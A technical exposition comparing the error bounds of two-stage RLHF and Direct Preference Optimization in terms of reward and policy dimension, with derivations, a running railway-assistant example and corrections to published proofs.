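# How preference-learning error depends on reward dimension and policy dimension

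## The two methods and the two dimensions

Preference learning trains a system on human comparisons. A person sees two outputs for the same input and marks the better one, and the system learns from many such comparisons to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and from worked examples. One reason they use it is that people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal answer or grade one on an absolute scale.

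Two methods are widely used. Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF) first fits a reward model, a function that scores responses, to the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which omits the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), derives both methods from the same objective and links their relative merits to how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how wrong the models are.

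Two-stage RLHF uses human labels to estimate the parameters of a reward, while DPO uses them to estimate the parameters of a policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) analysed both methods for rewards and policies simple enough to allow exact theory. Their error bounds depend on the number of reward parameters for RLHF and the number of policy parameters for DPO.

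### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The theory starts from a finite set of prompts $x$, a finite set of responses $y$ and a distribution $\rho$ over prompts. Each complete response counts as a single choice, and no response affects the next prompt, a setting known as a contextual bandit. Every prompt–response pair has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ between 0 and 1, which nobody observes directly. What people reveal is a preference, and the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, links the two:

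$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses of equal reward each win half the time. A difference of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance of winning, and a difference of 1, the largest the scale allows, gives it 73%. The labels are therefore noisy by construction, and even the best possible response loses to the worst possible one in more than a quarter of comparisons. The model also assumes a single reward behind all the labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unreasonable when many raters contribute to one dataset, though they adopt it for most of their analysis.

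The formula depends only on differences in reward. If someone adds 0.2 to the reward of every response to one particular prompt, no preference probability changes, so the shift is undetectable from any number of comparisons. The shift is harmless because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. However, a reward's coefficients may need a further constraint to be unique.

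### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

A linear reward model describes each prompt–response pair by a fixed vector of $d_R$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and scores the pair by a weighted sum:

$$r_\omega(x,y) = \omega^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad \omega \in \mathbb{R}^{d_R}.$$

The reward dimension $d_R$ is the number of weights to learn. Nika and colleagues limit the length of each feature vector to 1 and the length of $\omega$ to a constant $F$. For language models, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the features from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, so $\omega$ is a new last layer and the only trainable part. They note that this is a simplification, because OpenAI also adjusted the features during reward training for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made the two-stage method well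 known.

A log-linear policy has its own feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, with $d_P$ entries, and turns a weighted sum of them into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \psi(x,y'))}, \qquad \theta \in \mathbb{R}^{d_P}.$$

Here the policy dimension $d_P$ is the number of weights. The features again have length at most 1, and $\theta$ has length at most a constant $B$. The denominator is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$, whose log is $\theta^\top(\psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2))$.

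### Two-stage RLHF

The dataset consists of $n$ comparisons $(x_i, y_i^w, y_i^l)$, where $y_i^w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y_i^l$ the one that lost. In the first stage, two-stage RLHF chooses the reward under which these outcomes are most probable. Writing $\bar\phi_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^w) - \phi(x_i,y_i^l)$ for the difference in features, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLHF}}(\omega) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(\omega^\top \bar\phi_i\big).$$

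This is ordinary logistic regression with $d_R$ coefficients. During fitting, each comparison changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong outcome, so comparisons that the model already orders confidently and correctly have little effect.

The second stage takes the fitted reward $\hat r$ and looks for a policy that scores well on it without moving far from a fixed reference policy $\mu$, in practice usually the model as it stood before preference training. It maximizes the KL-regularized objective

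$$\mathcal{V}^{\pi}_{\hat r} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)$ is the average, over prompts and over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x))$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The regularization strength $\beta$ sets the price of departure. The penalty has a purpose beyond mathematical convenience: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and a policy that wanders off can collect high scores for bad responses.

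The second stage produces a log-linear policy with all $d_P$ parameters, but it uses no human labels. The policy generates responses to $m$ prompts, and the reward model scores them. The number $m$ is separate from $n$. Nika and colleagues write the same dataset for both stages to keep the notation short, but their guarantees assume independent data, for instance one dataset split into two halves. They also assume at first that each optimization problem is solved exactly.

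### The optimal policy in closed form, and its inversion

When the maximization runs over all possible policies, it has an explicit solution. For a single prompt, the regularized objective under a reward $r$ rearranges to

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*_r(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

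with

$$\pi^*_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\mu(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*_r$ itself. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two responses, with rewards 0.8 and 0.3, and $\mu$ gives each a probability of one half. The optimal policy then chooses the better response 62% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

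Computing $Z(x)$ for a language model would require a sum over every possible text. DPO avoids it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_r(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains, $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x))$, is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues put it where the reward model used to stand:

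$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This substitution now appears in textbooks. For example, the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives DPO by inserting the inverted closed form into the reward-fitting problem.

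The loss simplifies further when the policy and the reference policy are both log-linear. If the reference policy has weights $\theta_\mu$, and $\bar\psi_i$ is the winning response's policy features minus the losing response's, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)^\top\bar\psi_i$. (The version that Nika and colleagues print for general $\mu$ is missing a factor $\beta$ in front of the reference term.) So DPO is also a logistic regression on the same $n$ labels, but with $d_P$ coefficients instead of the $d_R$ in the first stage of RLHF.

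How firmly the labels fix those coefficients depends on which comparisons people made as well as on how many. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the data contain no information about the weight on politeness. To measure this, average the products of the feature differences into a matrix $\Sigma_R = \frac1n\sum_i \bar\phi_i\bar\phi_i^\top$. Its smallest eigenvalue, $s_{\min}$, shows how much the compared responses vary along the direction in which they vary least. The coverage number for the reward features is

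$$\Lambda_R = \left\|(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\right\|_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s_{\min}+\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the quantity finite. The same formula with $\bar\psi_i$ gives $\Lambda_P$ for the policy features. A large coverage number is bad news, since it means that some combination of features went almost untested.

Coverage depends on dimension. Feature vectors of length at most 1 have differences of length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_R$ sum to at most 4, and the smallest of the $d_R$ eigenvalues is at most $4/d_R$. When $\lambda$ is negligible, the coverage number is therefore at least $\sqrt{d_R}/2$ for the reward features and at least $\sqrt{d_P}/2$ for the policy features, even with the best choice of comparisons.

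### Two ways to measure the loss

A policy can fall short in two senses. Let $V^\pi_{r^*}$ be its expected true reward, without any penalty, and let $V^{\text{opt}}_{r^*}$ be the highest value that any policy reaches. The suboptimality gap is

$$G(\pi) = V^{\text{opt}}_{r^*} - V^{\pi}_{r^*}.$$

Both methods, though, aim at the objective with the KL penalty. Let $\mathcal{V}^*_{r^*}$ be the best value of that objective under the true reward. The regularized gap is

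$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \mathcal{V}^*_{r^*} - \mathcal{V}^{\pi}_{r^*}.$$

Nika and colleagues judge the methods by the first measure. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, who use the same two dimensions for more general model classes, judge them by the regularized value. To pass from one to the other one needs the difference $D(\pi) = G(\pi) - \mathcal{G}(\pi)$, which works out as

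$$D(\pi) = \big(V^{\text{opt}}_{r^*} - \mathcal{V}^*_{r^*}\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The bracket is the same for every policy. It lies between $\beta$ times the regularized optimum's divergence from $\mu$ and $\beta$ times the unregularized optimum's divergence from $\mu$. Nika and colleagues use these limits to bound $D$.

The example with two responses shows why $D$ matters. At $\beta = 1$, the regularized optimum has a regularized gap of zero, but its reward is still 0.19 below the maximum because the penalty keeps it close to choosing evenly between the two responses. All of this loss is $D$, and more data would not reduce it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.003. $D$ can also be negative. A policy that always picks the better response has no suboptimality gap, but its regularized gap at $\beta = 1$ is 0.47, so $D = -0.47$.

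### Why the dimensions can differ

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy shows what a policy class has to represent:

$$\log \pi^*_{r^*}(y\mid x) = \frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta} + \log\mu(y\mid x) - \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the normalizer, which every log-linear policy includes automatically. The policy features must represent the other two terms. A policy therefore has to capture what people value in a response, as a reward model must, and also everything that makes one text more probable than another under $\mu$, such as grammar, vocabulary and subject.

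DPO's derivation takes for granted that the policy class can do this. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the closed form holds for an unrestricted class, one with a free probability for every response to every prompt, whereas a class with $d$ parameters can express only a $d$-dimensional set of implicit rewards. A class that does contain the target is called realizable. For the linear case, Lemma 4.1 of Nika and colleagues gives a condition under which the policy class is realizable whatever the true reward in the linear class. The reference policy must be log-linear, and the span of the reward features must lie inside the span of the policy features. (The lemma speaks of column spaces, which is right only if each column of the matrix holds one feature's values across all prompt–response pairs.)

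In concrete terms, each reward feature must be a weighted sum of policy features, with the same weights for every pair. Collect those weights in a matrix $M$ with $d_R$ rows and $d_P$ columns, so that $\phi(x,y) = M\psi(x,y)$. If $\omega^*$ denotes the weights of the true reward, then the policy with weights

$$\theta^* = \theta_\mu + \frac{1}{\beta}M^\top\omega^*$$

is exactly the optimal regularized policy. The published proof omits the factor $1/\beta$. That makes no difference to the spans, but it does matter for the limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$: as $\beta$ falls, $\theta^*$ moves away from $\theta_\mu$, and a policy class with a fixed $B$ may eventually exclude it.

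The condition implies that the reward features cannot have a higher rank than the policy features, where rank is the number of linearly independent features. If no reward feature is redundant, DPO can therefore be realizable for every linear reward only when the policy dimension $d_P$ is at least as large as the reward dimension $d_R$. Features that depend only on the prompt are an exception, but they do not matter because the normalizer absorbs them.

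A policy class can have as many dimensions as the reward class and still not contain the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three responses and a single-parameter policy whose feature takes the values 1, −1 and 0 on the three responses. With a uniform reference policy, its implicit rewards are multiples of (1, −1, 0), up to a shared constant. The true rewards are (2, 3, 1), equivalent to (1, 2, 0), which is not a multiple of (1, −1, 0) even after adding a constant. The optimal policy is therefore outside the policy class, although a reward model with one well-chosen feature would fit the true rewards perfectly ($d_R = d_P = 1$).

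The condition can hold even when the policy dimension is only slightly larger than the reward dimension. For example, adding a suitably scaled $\log\mu$ to the $d_R$ reward features gives a policy class of dimension $d_R + 1$ that satisfies it. The difference is large when the policy's features come from a general language model and the reward's features come from a short list of things that people care about.

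The relative size of the reward model and the policy varies in practice. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion. According to Swamy and colleagues, developers more usually use the same architecture for both. They take the policy network, often from the same checkpoint, and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, so the two models have about the same number of parameters. Nika and colleagues allow that the two dimensions may be similar in the contextual bandit and expect a wider gap in problems with many successive decisions.

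### A running example

Suppose a railway company wants an assistant to answer passengers' questions. Its staff give each answer ten scores, including whether the fare is correct, whether the answer mentions the applicable refund rule, whether it tells the passenger what to do next, how polite it is and how long it is. The true reward is a weighted sum of these ten scores, so $d_R = 10$. The policy uses the last hidden layer of a small, frozen language model, which outputs 1,000 numbers for each question and answer. These numbers encode spelling, sentence structure, station names, the language of the reply and much else that the reference policy needs to write plausible answers, so $d_P = 1{,}000$. We assume the span condition holds, so each of the ten scores is a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers.

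The company collects $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons. The first stage of RLHF uses them to estimate 10 weights, or 1,000 comparisons per weight, while DPO uses them to estimate 1,000 weights, or 10 comparisons per weight. The optimal policy differs from the reference policy only by $M^\top\omega^*/\beta$, which has ten degrees of freedom, but plain DPO searches all 1,000 directions because it lacks the matrix $M$.

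The coverage number also differs. Even with ideally chosen pairs and a negligible $\lambda$, it is at least 1.6 for the ten scores and at least 15.8 for the 1,000 policy features. Real pairs would make it higher for the policy features, because the reference policy writes both answers, nearly always in correct sentences and in the passenger's language, so the staff almost never see two answers that differ in those respects.

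## The argument that two-stage learning pays only for reward dimension

Two-stage RLHF uses human labels only once, to fit the reward. If the span condition holds and the second stage finds the exact optimum, it ends at the policy weights

$$\hat\theta = \theta_\mu + \frac{1}{\beta} M^\top \hat\omega,$$

where the fitted reward weights $\hat\omega$ are the only quantity on the right that depends on the labels. In the railway example, noise in the labels can therefore push the policy off course in only ten directions, while it can push DPO off course in all 1,000.

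Nika and colleagues derived error bounds from this idea. If we ignore constants, logarithms, coverage numbers and the regularization term $D$, the error is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for two-stage RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. Both bounds depend on the same fact about logistic regression.

### How precisely comparisons determine a reward

Zhu and colleagues proved the fact in the form that the two-stage bound needs. Suppose the true reward is linear with weights $\omega^*$, and $\hat\omega$ are the weights that make the observed comparisons most probable. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

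$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma_R+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{S_R^2\,n}+\lambda F^2}, \qquad S_R=\frac{1}{2+e^{-2F}+e^{2F}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant and $\|v\|_A$ stands for $\sqrt{v^\top A v}$.

When $\lambda = 0$, the square of the norm on the left is the average of $\big((\hat\omega-\omega^*)^\top\bar\phi_i\big)^2$ over the dataset, which is the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the data, but gives only a weak guarantee for pairs that differ from them.

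The proof compares two properties of the loss, its slope at the true weights and its curvature. The slope is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{RLHF}}(\omega^*) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-\sigma(\omega^{*\top}\bar\phi_i)\big)\,\bar\phi_i .$$

With unlimited data it would be zero, because the pull from the comparisons that the better response wins would exactly balance the pull from those it loses. With $n$ comparisons some noise remains. If $p_i$ is the probability that a given response wins comparison $i$, the expected squared size of this noise, in the norm that matches the data, is

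$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\bar\phi_i^\top(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1}\bar\phi_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{4n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_R\big) \;\le\; \frac{d_R}{4n}.$$

The trace is a sum of $d_R$ numbers, one for each direction in feature space, and none of them exceeds 1. Each direction therefore contributes noise of at most $1/(4n)$, so the total is at most $d_R/(4n)$. Zhu and colleagues use a concentration inequality to turn this bound on the expectation into one that holds with high probability, which adds a $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

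Curvature limits how far this noise can move the estimate. Let $\Delta=\hat\omega-\omega^*$. The loss curves upwards by at least $S_R$ in the data norm, since $S_R$ is the lowest slope that the sigmoid can have when reward differences stay between $-2F$ and $2F$. The fitted weights also have a loss no higher than the true weights. For $\lambda=0$, these two facts together give

$$\frac{S_R}{2}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_R} \le -\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{RLHF}}(\omega^*)^\top\Delta \le \|\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{RLHF}}(\omega^*)\|_{\Sigma_R^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_R}.$$

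Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_R}$ leaves an error of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}/S_R$. The extra term $\lambda F^2$ covers the case in which $\Sigma_R$ has no inverse. It does not worsen the rate if $\lambda$ is of order $d_R/n$ or smaller.

The lemma is stated with $F$ in the exponents of $S_R$, but its proof gives $2F$, which Nika and colleagues use. Either version can make the constant very large. With $2F$, the factor $1/S_R$ is 405 at $F=3$. The reward class of Nika and colleagues allows a smaller constant because it contains only rewards between 0 and 1. No reward difference then exceeds 1, so the curvature is at least 0.197 and the factor falls to about 5.

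The argument depends on the reward being linear in its parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar bound with an additional term that does not shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave removing that term as an open problem.

### From reward error to the two-stage bound

Write $\pi^*$ for the optimal regularized policy under the true reward, $\hat r$ for the fitted reward and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that two-stage RLHF returns. The regularized gap is the difference between the values of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ under the true reward. Adding and subtracting their values under the fitted reward splits it into three parts:

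$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi) = \big(\mathcal V^{\pi^*}_{r^*}-\mathcal V^{\pi^*}_{\hat r}\big) + \big(\mathcal V^{\pi^*}_{\hat r}-\mathcal V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r}\big) + \big(\mathcal V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r}-\mathcal V^{\hat\pi}_{r^*}\big).$$

The middle bracket compares two policies under the fitted reward. Since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for that reward, the bracket cannot be positive, and it drops out of the upper bound. This is the step that removes the policy dimension. (The second stage does use a sample of prompts, for which Nika and colleagues add a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.)

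The paper's proof compares $\hat\pi$ with the optimal policy for the fitted reward, so it requires that policy to be log-linear too, a condition the theorem does not list. Comparing $\hat\pi$ directly with $\pi^*$ avoids this condition and requires only that $\pi^*$ is log-linear, which the paper assumes throughout.

Each of the remaining brackets evaluates one policy under two rewards, so the KL penalties cancel. What is left is linear in the error of the weights:

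$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi) \le (\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v, \qquad v = \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi^*}[\phi(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\hat\pi}[\phi(x,y)].$$

An error in the weight on politeness does damage only to the extent that the two policies differ in average politeness. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two factors:

$$(\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v \le \|v\|_{(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1}}\;\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma_R+\lambda I}.$$

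The vector $v$ is a difference of two averages of vectors of length at most 1, so its length is at most 2 and the first factor is at most $2\Lambda_R$. The result of Zhu and colleagues bounds the second factor. Together they give Theorem 4.1 of Nika and colleagues:

$$G(\hat\pi) = D(\hat\pi)+\Theta(\Lambda_R\,\varepsilon_R), \qquad \varepsilon_R^2 = \lambda F^2+\frac{d_R+\log(6/\delta)}{n\,S_R^2}.$$

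The coverage number appears to the first power, as it should. The policy dimension does not appear, and $\beta$ appears only inside $D$.

Only the upper bound in this $\Theta$ applies to every problem that meets the assumptions, although the symbol usually means that a quantity grows at exactly the stated rate, up to constants. The derivation above proves that upper bound on the error of two-stage RLHF. The lower bound is a minimax result, Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues, that covers every possible learning method. For more than six features and enough data, they construct a family of problems such that any method has an error of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d_R/n}$ on some member of the family. Two-stage RLHF may still do much better than the stated rate on an easier problem.

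The upper and lower bounds also use different coverage numbers. The lower bound uses the $\Lambda$ of Zhu and colleagues, which measures how well the data cover only the optimal policy's responses. The upper bound uses $\Lambda_R$, which measures coverage in the worst-covered direction. On the problems that Zhu and colleagues construct, $\Lambda_R$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d_R/6}$, ignoring features that no response has. The upper bound therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{d_R}$ on the same problems that are supposed to show it is tight.

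Plain maximum likelihood cannot in general remove this difference. Zhu and colleagues show why with an example that has four possible responses. People compare responses 1 and 2 many times, but compare responses 2 and 3 only once. Response 3 is much better than response 2, but response 2 wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward gives credit to a feature that responses 1 and 2 share, and the greedy policy chooses one of them instead of response 4, which is the best. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons people make. Zhu and colleagues fix this with a pessimistic method, which ranks policies by the lowest value that the data leave plausible and matches their lower bound. Theorem 4.1 is consistent with the example, because $\Lambda_R$ grows like $\sqrt n$ there, so the theorem's bound never falls.

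In the lower half, Nika and colleagues apply the minimax result of Zhu and colleagues by letting the reference policy be the optimal policy. This step needs care because the result covers learners who see only comparisons, and a learner who also receives the optimal policy could return it and lose nothing. The result carries over if the reference policy is fixed in advance, without knowledge of the true reward. It then bounds the whole suboptimality gap $G$, including $D$.

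### The DPO bound

DPO has no intermediate reward model, so the proof works directly with the policy weights. Its starting point is the identity behind the closed-form optimum, which implies that for any policy

$$\mathcal G(\pi) = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The regularized gap is $\beta$ times the divergence of the learned policy from the optimal one. Under the span condition $\pi^*$ is log-linear, with weights $\theta^*$. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights that DPO finds, and define the log-sum-exp function

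$$A(\theta) = \sum_x\rho(x)\log\sum_y\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big).$$

Its gradient is the average feature vector under $\pi_\theta$. Its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the features under $\pi_\theta$, computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Writing out the divergence for two log-linear policies gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\tilde\theta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^*}) = A(\theta^*)-A(\tilde\theta)-\nabla A(\tilde\theta)^\top(\theta^*-\tilde\theta).$$

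The right side is the height of $A$ at $\theta^*$ above its tangent plane at $\tilde\theta$. The tangent plane matches $A$ to first order, so the height depends on the square of the distance between $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$, and halving the error in the weights cuts the gap to about a quarter. The first-order terms do not cancel in the two-stage derivation, which is why its bound contains $1/\sqrt n$ and this one contains $1/n$. Whether bounds derived in such different ways are comparable is a separate question.

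Nika and colleagues show that $A$ is 2-smooth, meaning that no second derivative exceeds 2 in any direction. It follows that

$$\mathcal G(\pi_{\tilde\theta}) \le \beta\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2 .$$

(Their proof takes the norm of an outer product to be the length of the vector, when it is the square of the length. The conclusion survives, because the variance of a quantity between −1 and 1 is at most 1.)

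The labels control the error in the data norm, and the smoothness bound uses ordinary length. Converting one into the other costs the largest eigenvalue of $(\Sigma_P+\lambda I)^{-1}$:

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2 \le \Lambda_P^2\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\Sigma_P+\lambda I}.$$

It remains to bound the error of DPO's logistic regression. The coefficients in that regression are $\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$, so the argument of Zhu and colleagues limits $\beta\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|$ to order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and hence

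$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\Sigma_P} \lesssim \frac{d_P}{\beta^2 n}.$$

A small $\beta$ makes the weights harder to estimate. The comparisons determine implicit rewards with a certain precision, and an implicit reward is $\beta$ times a difference of weights, so the same uncertainty about rewards becomes a larger uncertainty about weights. Putting the pieces together, and taking $\lambda$ as negligible,

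$$\mathcal G(\pi_{\tilde\theta}) \lesssim \beta\cdot\Lambda_P^2\cdot\frac{d_P}{\beta^2 n} = \frac{\Lambda_P^2\,d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Theorem 4.2 of Nika and colleagues keeps the term in $\lambda$ and has $\Lambda_P$ as a common factor:

$$G(\pi_{\tilde\theta})-D(\pi_{\tilde\theta}) = \Theta\!\left(\Lambda_P\Big[\beta\lambda B^2+\frac{d_P+1}{\beta n}\Big]\right).$$

The rate in $d_P$, $\beta$ and $n$ agrees with the derivation, but the proof contains several slips. The first line after the smoothness step is missing a factor $\beta$, which returns in the next line. Theorem J.7, a regression bound quoted from a 2016 paper by Shah and colleagues, has $d/(\beta n)$ where it needs $d/(\beta^2 n)$. With the printed version, the $\beta$ from the smoothness step would cancel and the final rate would be $d_P/n$. These two slips do not affect the theorem, but the theorem also has the wrong power of the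 coverage number. The paper defines $\Lambda_P$ through the matrix power $-1/2$, so the common factor should be $\Lambda_P^2$. The "+1" comes from treating the reference policy's log-ratio as one more feature, which is unnecessary when the reference policy is log-linear.

The theorem also requires a minimum number of comparisons. The main text gives it as $n$ of order $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)/(\beta B^2)$, where $\Sigma_P^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, and Theorem J.7 has $\beta^2$ in the same place. The square must be right. Apart from a known offset, the regression contains $\beta$ and $\theta$ only through their product, whose length is at most $\beta B$, so any condition on the size of the weights has to involve $\beta B$ as a unit. In its corrected form,

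$$n \gtrsim \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)}{\beta^2B^2},$$

the condition means that the typical error in the weights is no longer than the largest weights the class allows. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_P$ sum to at most 4, so if all of them are positive the trace is at least $d_P^2/4$. The requirement can therefore grow with the square of the policy dimension.

The upper bound in this $\Theta$ applies to DPO on any problem that meets the assumptions. For the lower bound, Nika and colleagues choose policy features for which $A$ curves upwards by at least $\kappa>0$ in every direction, and show that DPO's gap is then at least of order $\kappa d_P/(\beta n)$. They treat $\kappa$ as a constant. However, the features have length at most 1, so their variances in the $d_P$ directions sum to at most 1. The smallest variance, which limits $\kappa$, is therefore at most $1/d_P$. This cancels the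 dimension in the bound, so the printed argument proves only that the gap is at least of order $1/(\beta n)$.

A large-sample calculation restores the dimension for a natural case. Suppose both responses in every pair come from a policy close to the optimum, and reward differences are small. Then $\Sigma_P$ is about twice the matrix of second derivatives of $A$, the expected value of $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\Sigma_P}$ is about $4d_P/(\beta^2 n)$, and

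$$\mathbb E\,[\mathcal G(\pi_{\tilde\theta})] \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac{4d_P}{\beta^2n} = \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The coverage number no longer appears, because errors in directions that the comparisons rarely test also rarely show up in the policy's responses. The result is the same wherever $\theta^*$ lies within the policy class, so DPO's error is no smaller when the optimal policy differs from the reference policy in only ten directions.

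The policy's log-linearity matters as much here as the reward's linearity did. Nika and colleagues show that if the policy's parameters are the response probabilities themselves, the gradient of the DPO loss is unbounded, because it contains the reciprocal of a probability that can be close to zero.

### How Nika and colleagues read the bounds

Nika and colleagues draw conclusions about dimension, sample size and $\beta$, mostly setting aside $D$ and the coverage numbers. For dimension, they compare $\sqrt{d_R}$ with $d_P$. They find that RLHF seems to do better on small samples even when the two dimensions are equal, and that its advantage grows when $d_R$ is much smaller than $d_P$.

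If both dimensions equal $d$ and $\beta$ stays fixed, larger samples eventually favor DPO, because its term falls as $1/n$ while the RLHF term falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. The DPO term becomes the smaller one once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. The paper gives RLHF the advantage when $n<d$, which it treats as the usual case for large language models, but this conclusion is weakly supported. When $n<d$ and $\beta\le1$, both the RLHF term $\sqrt{d/n}$ and the DPO term $d/(\beta n)$ exceed 1, the largest loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1, so neither rate guarantees anything.

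Their main comparison depends on how each method may choose $\beta$. The term $D$ is at most $\beta K$, where $K=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{opt}}_{r^*}\|\mu)$ is the divergence of the best unregularized policy from the reference policy. Nothing else in the two-stage bound depends on $\beta$, so RLHF can take $\beta$ close to zero and remove $D$. DPO cannot do this, because its other term grows as $1/\beta$. Its total is roughly

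$$\beta K+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

which is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/(nK)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{Kd_P/n}$. If $K$ is a constant, the best $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ and so is the resulting error. The comparison is then $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ against $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, with the same dependence on $n$, and only the dimensions separate the methods. To reach the same error, DPO needs about $d_P/d_R$ times as many comparisons.

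With the corrected coverage factor $\Lambda_P^2$ in the DPO term, the best $\beta$ becomes $\Lambda_P\sqrt{d_P/(nK)}$ and the total becomes $2\Lambda_P\sqrt{Kd_P/n}$. The coverage number therefore enters the total to the first power, as in the two-stage bound.

As $\beta$ shrinks, the limit $B$ must grow roughly as $1/\beta$ to keep the optimal policy in the policy class, a drawback that neither rate reflects. With a small $\beta$, two-stage RLHF also loses the penalty's protection against responses unlike those in the data. The theory permits this loss only because $\Lambda_R$ already accounts for the worst-covered direction.

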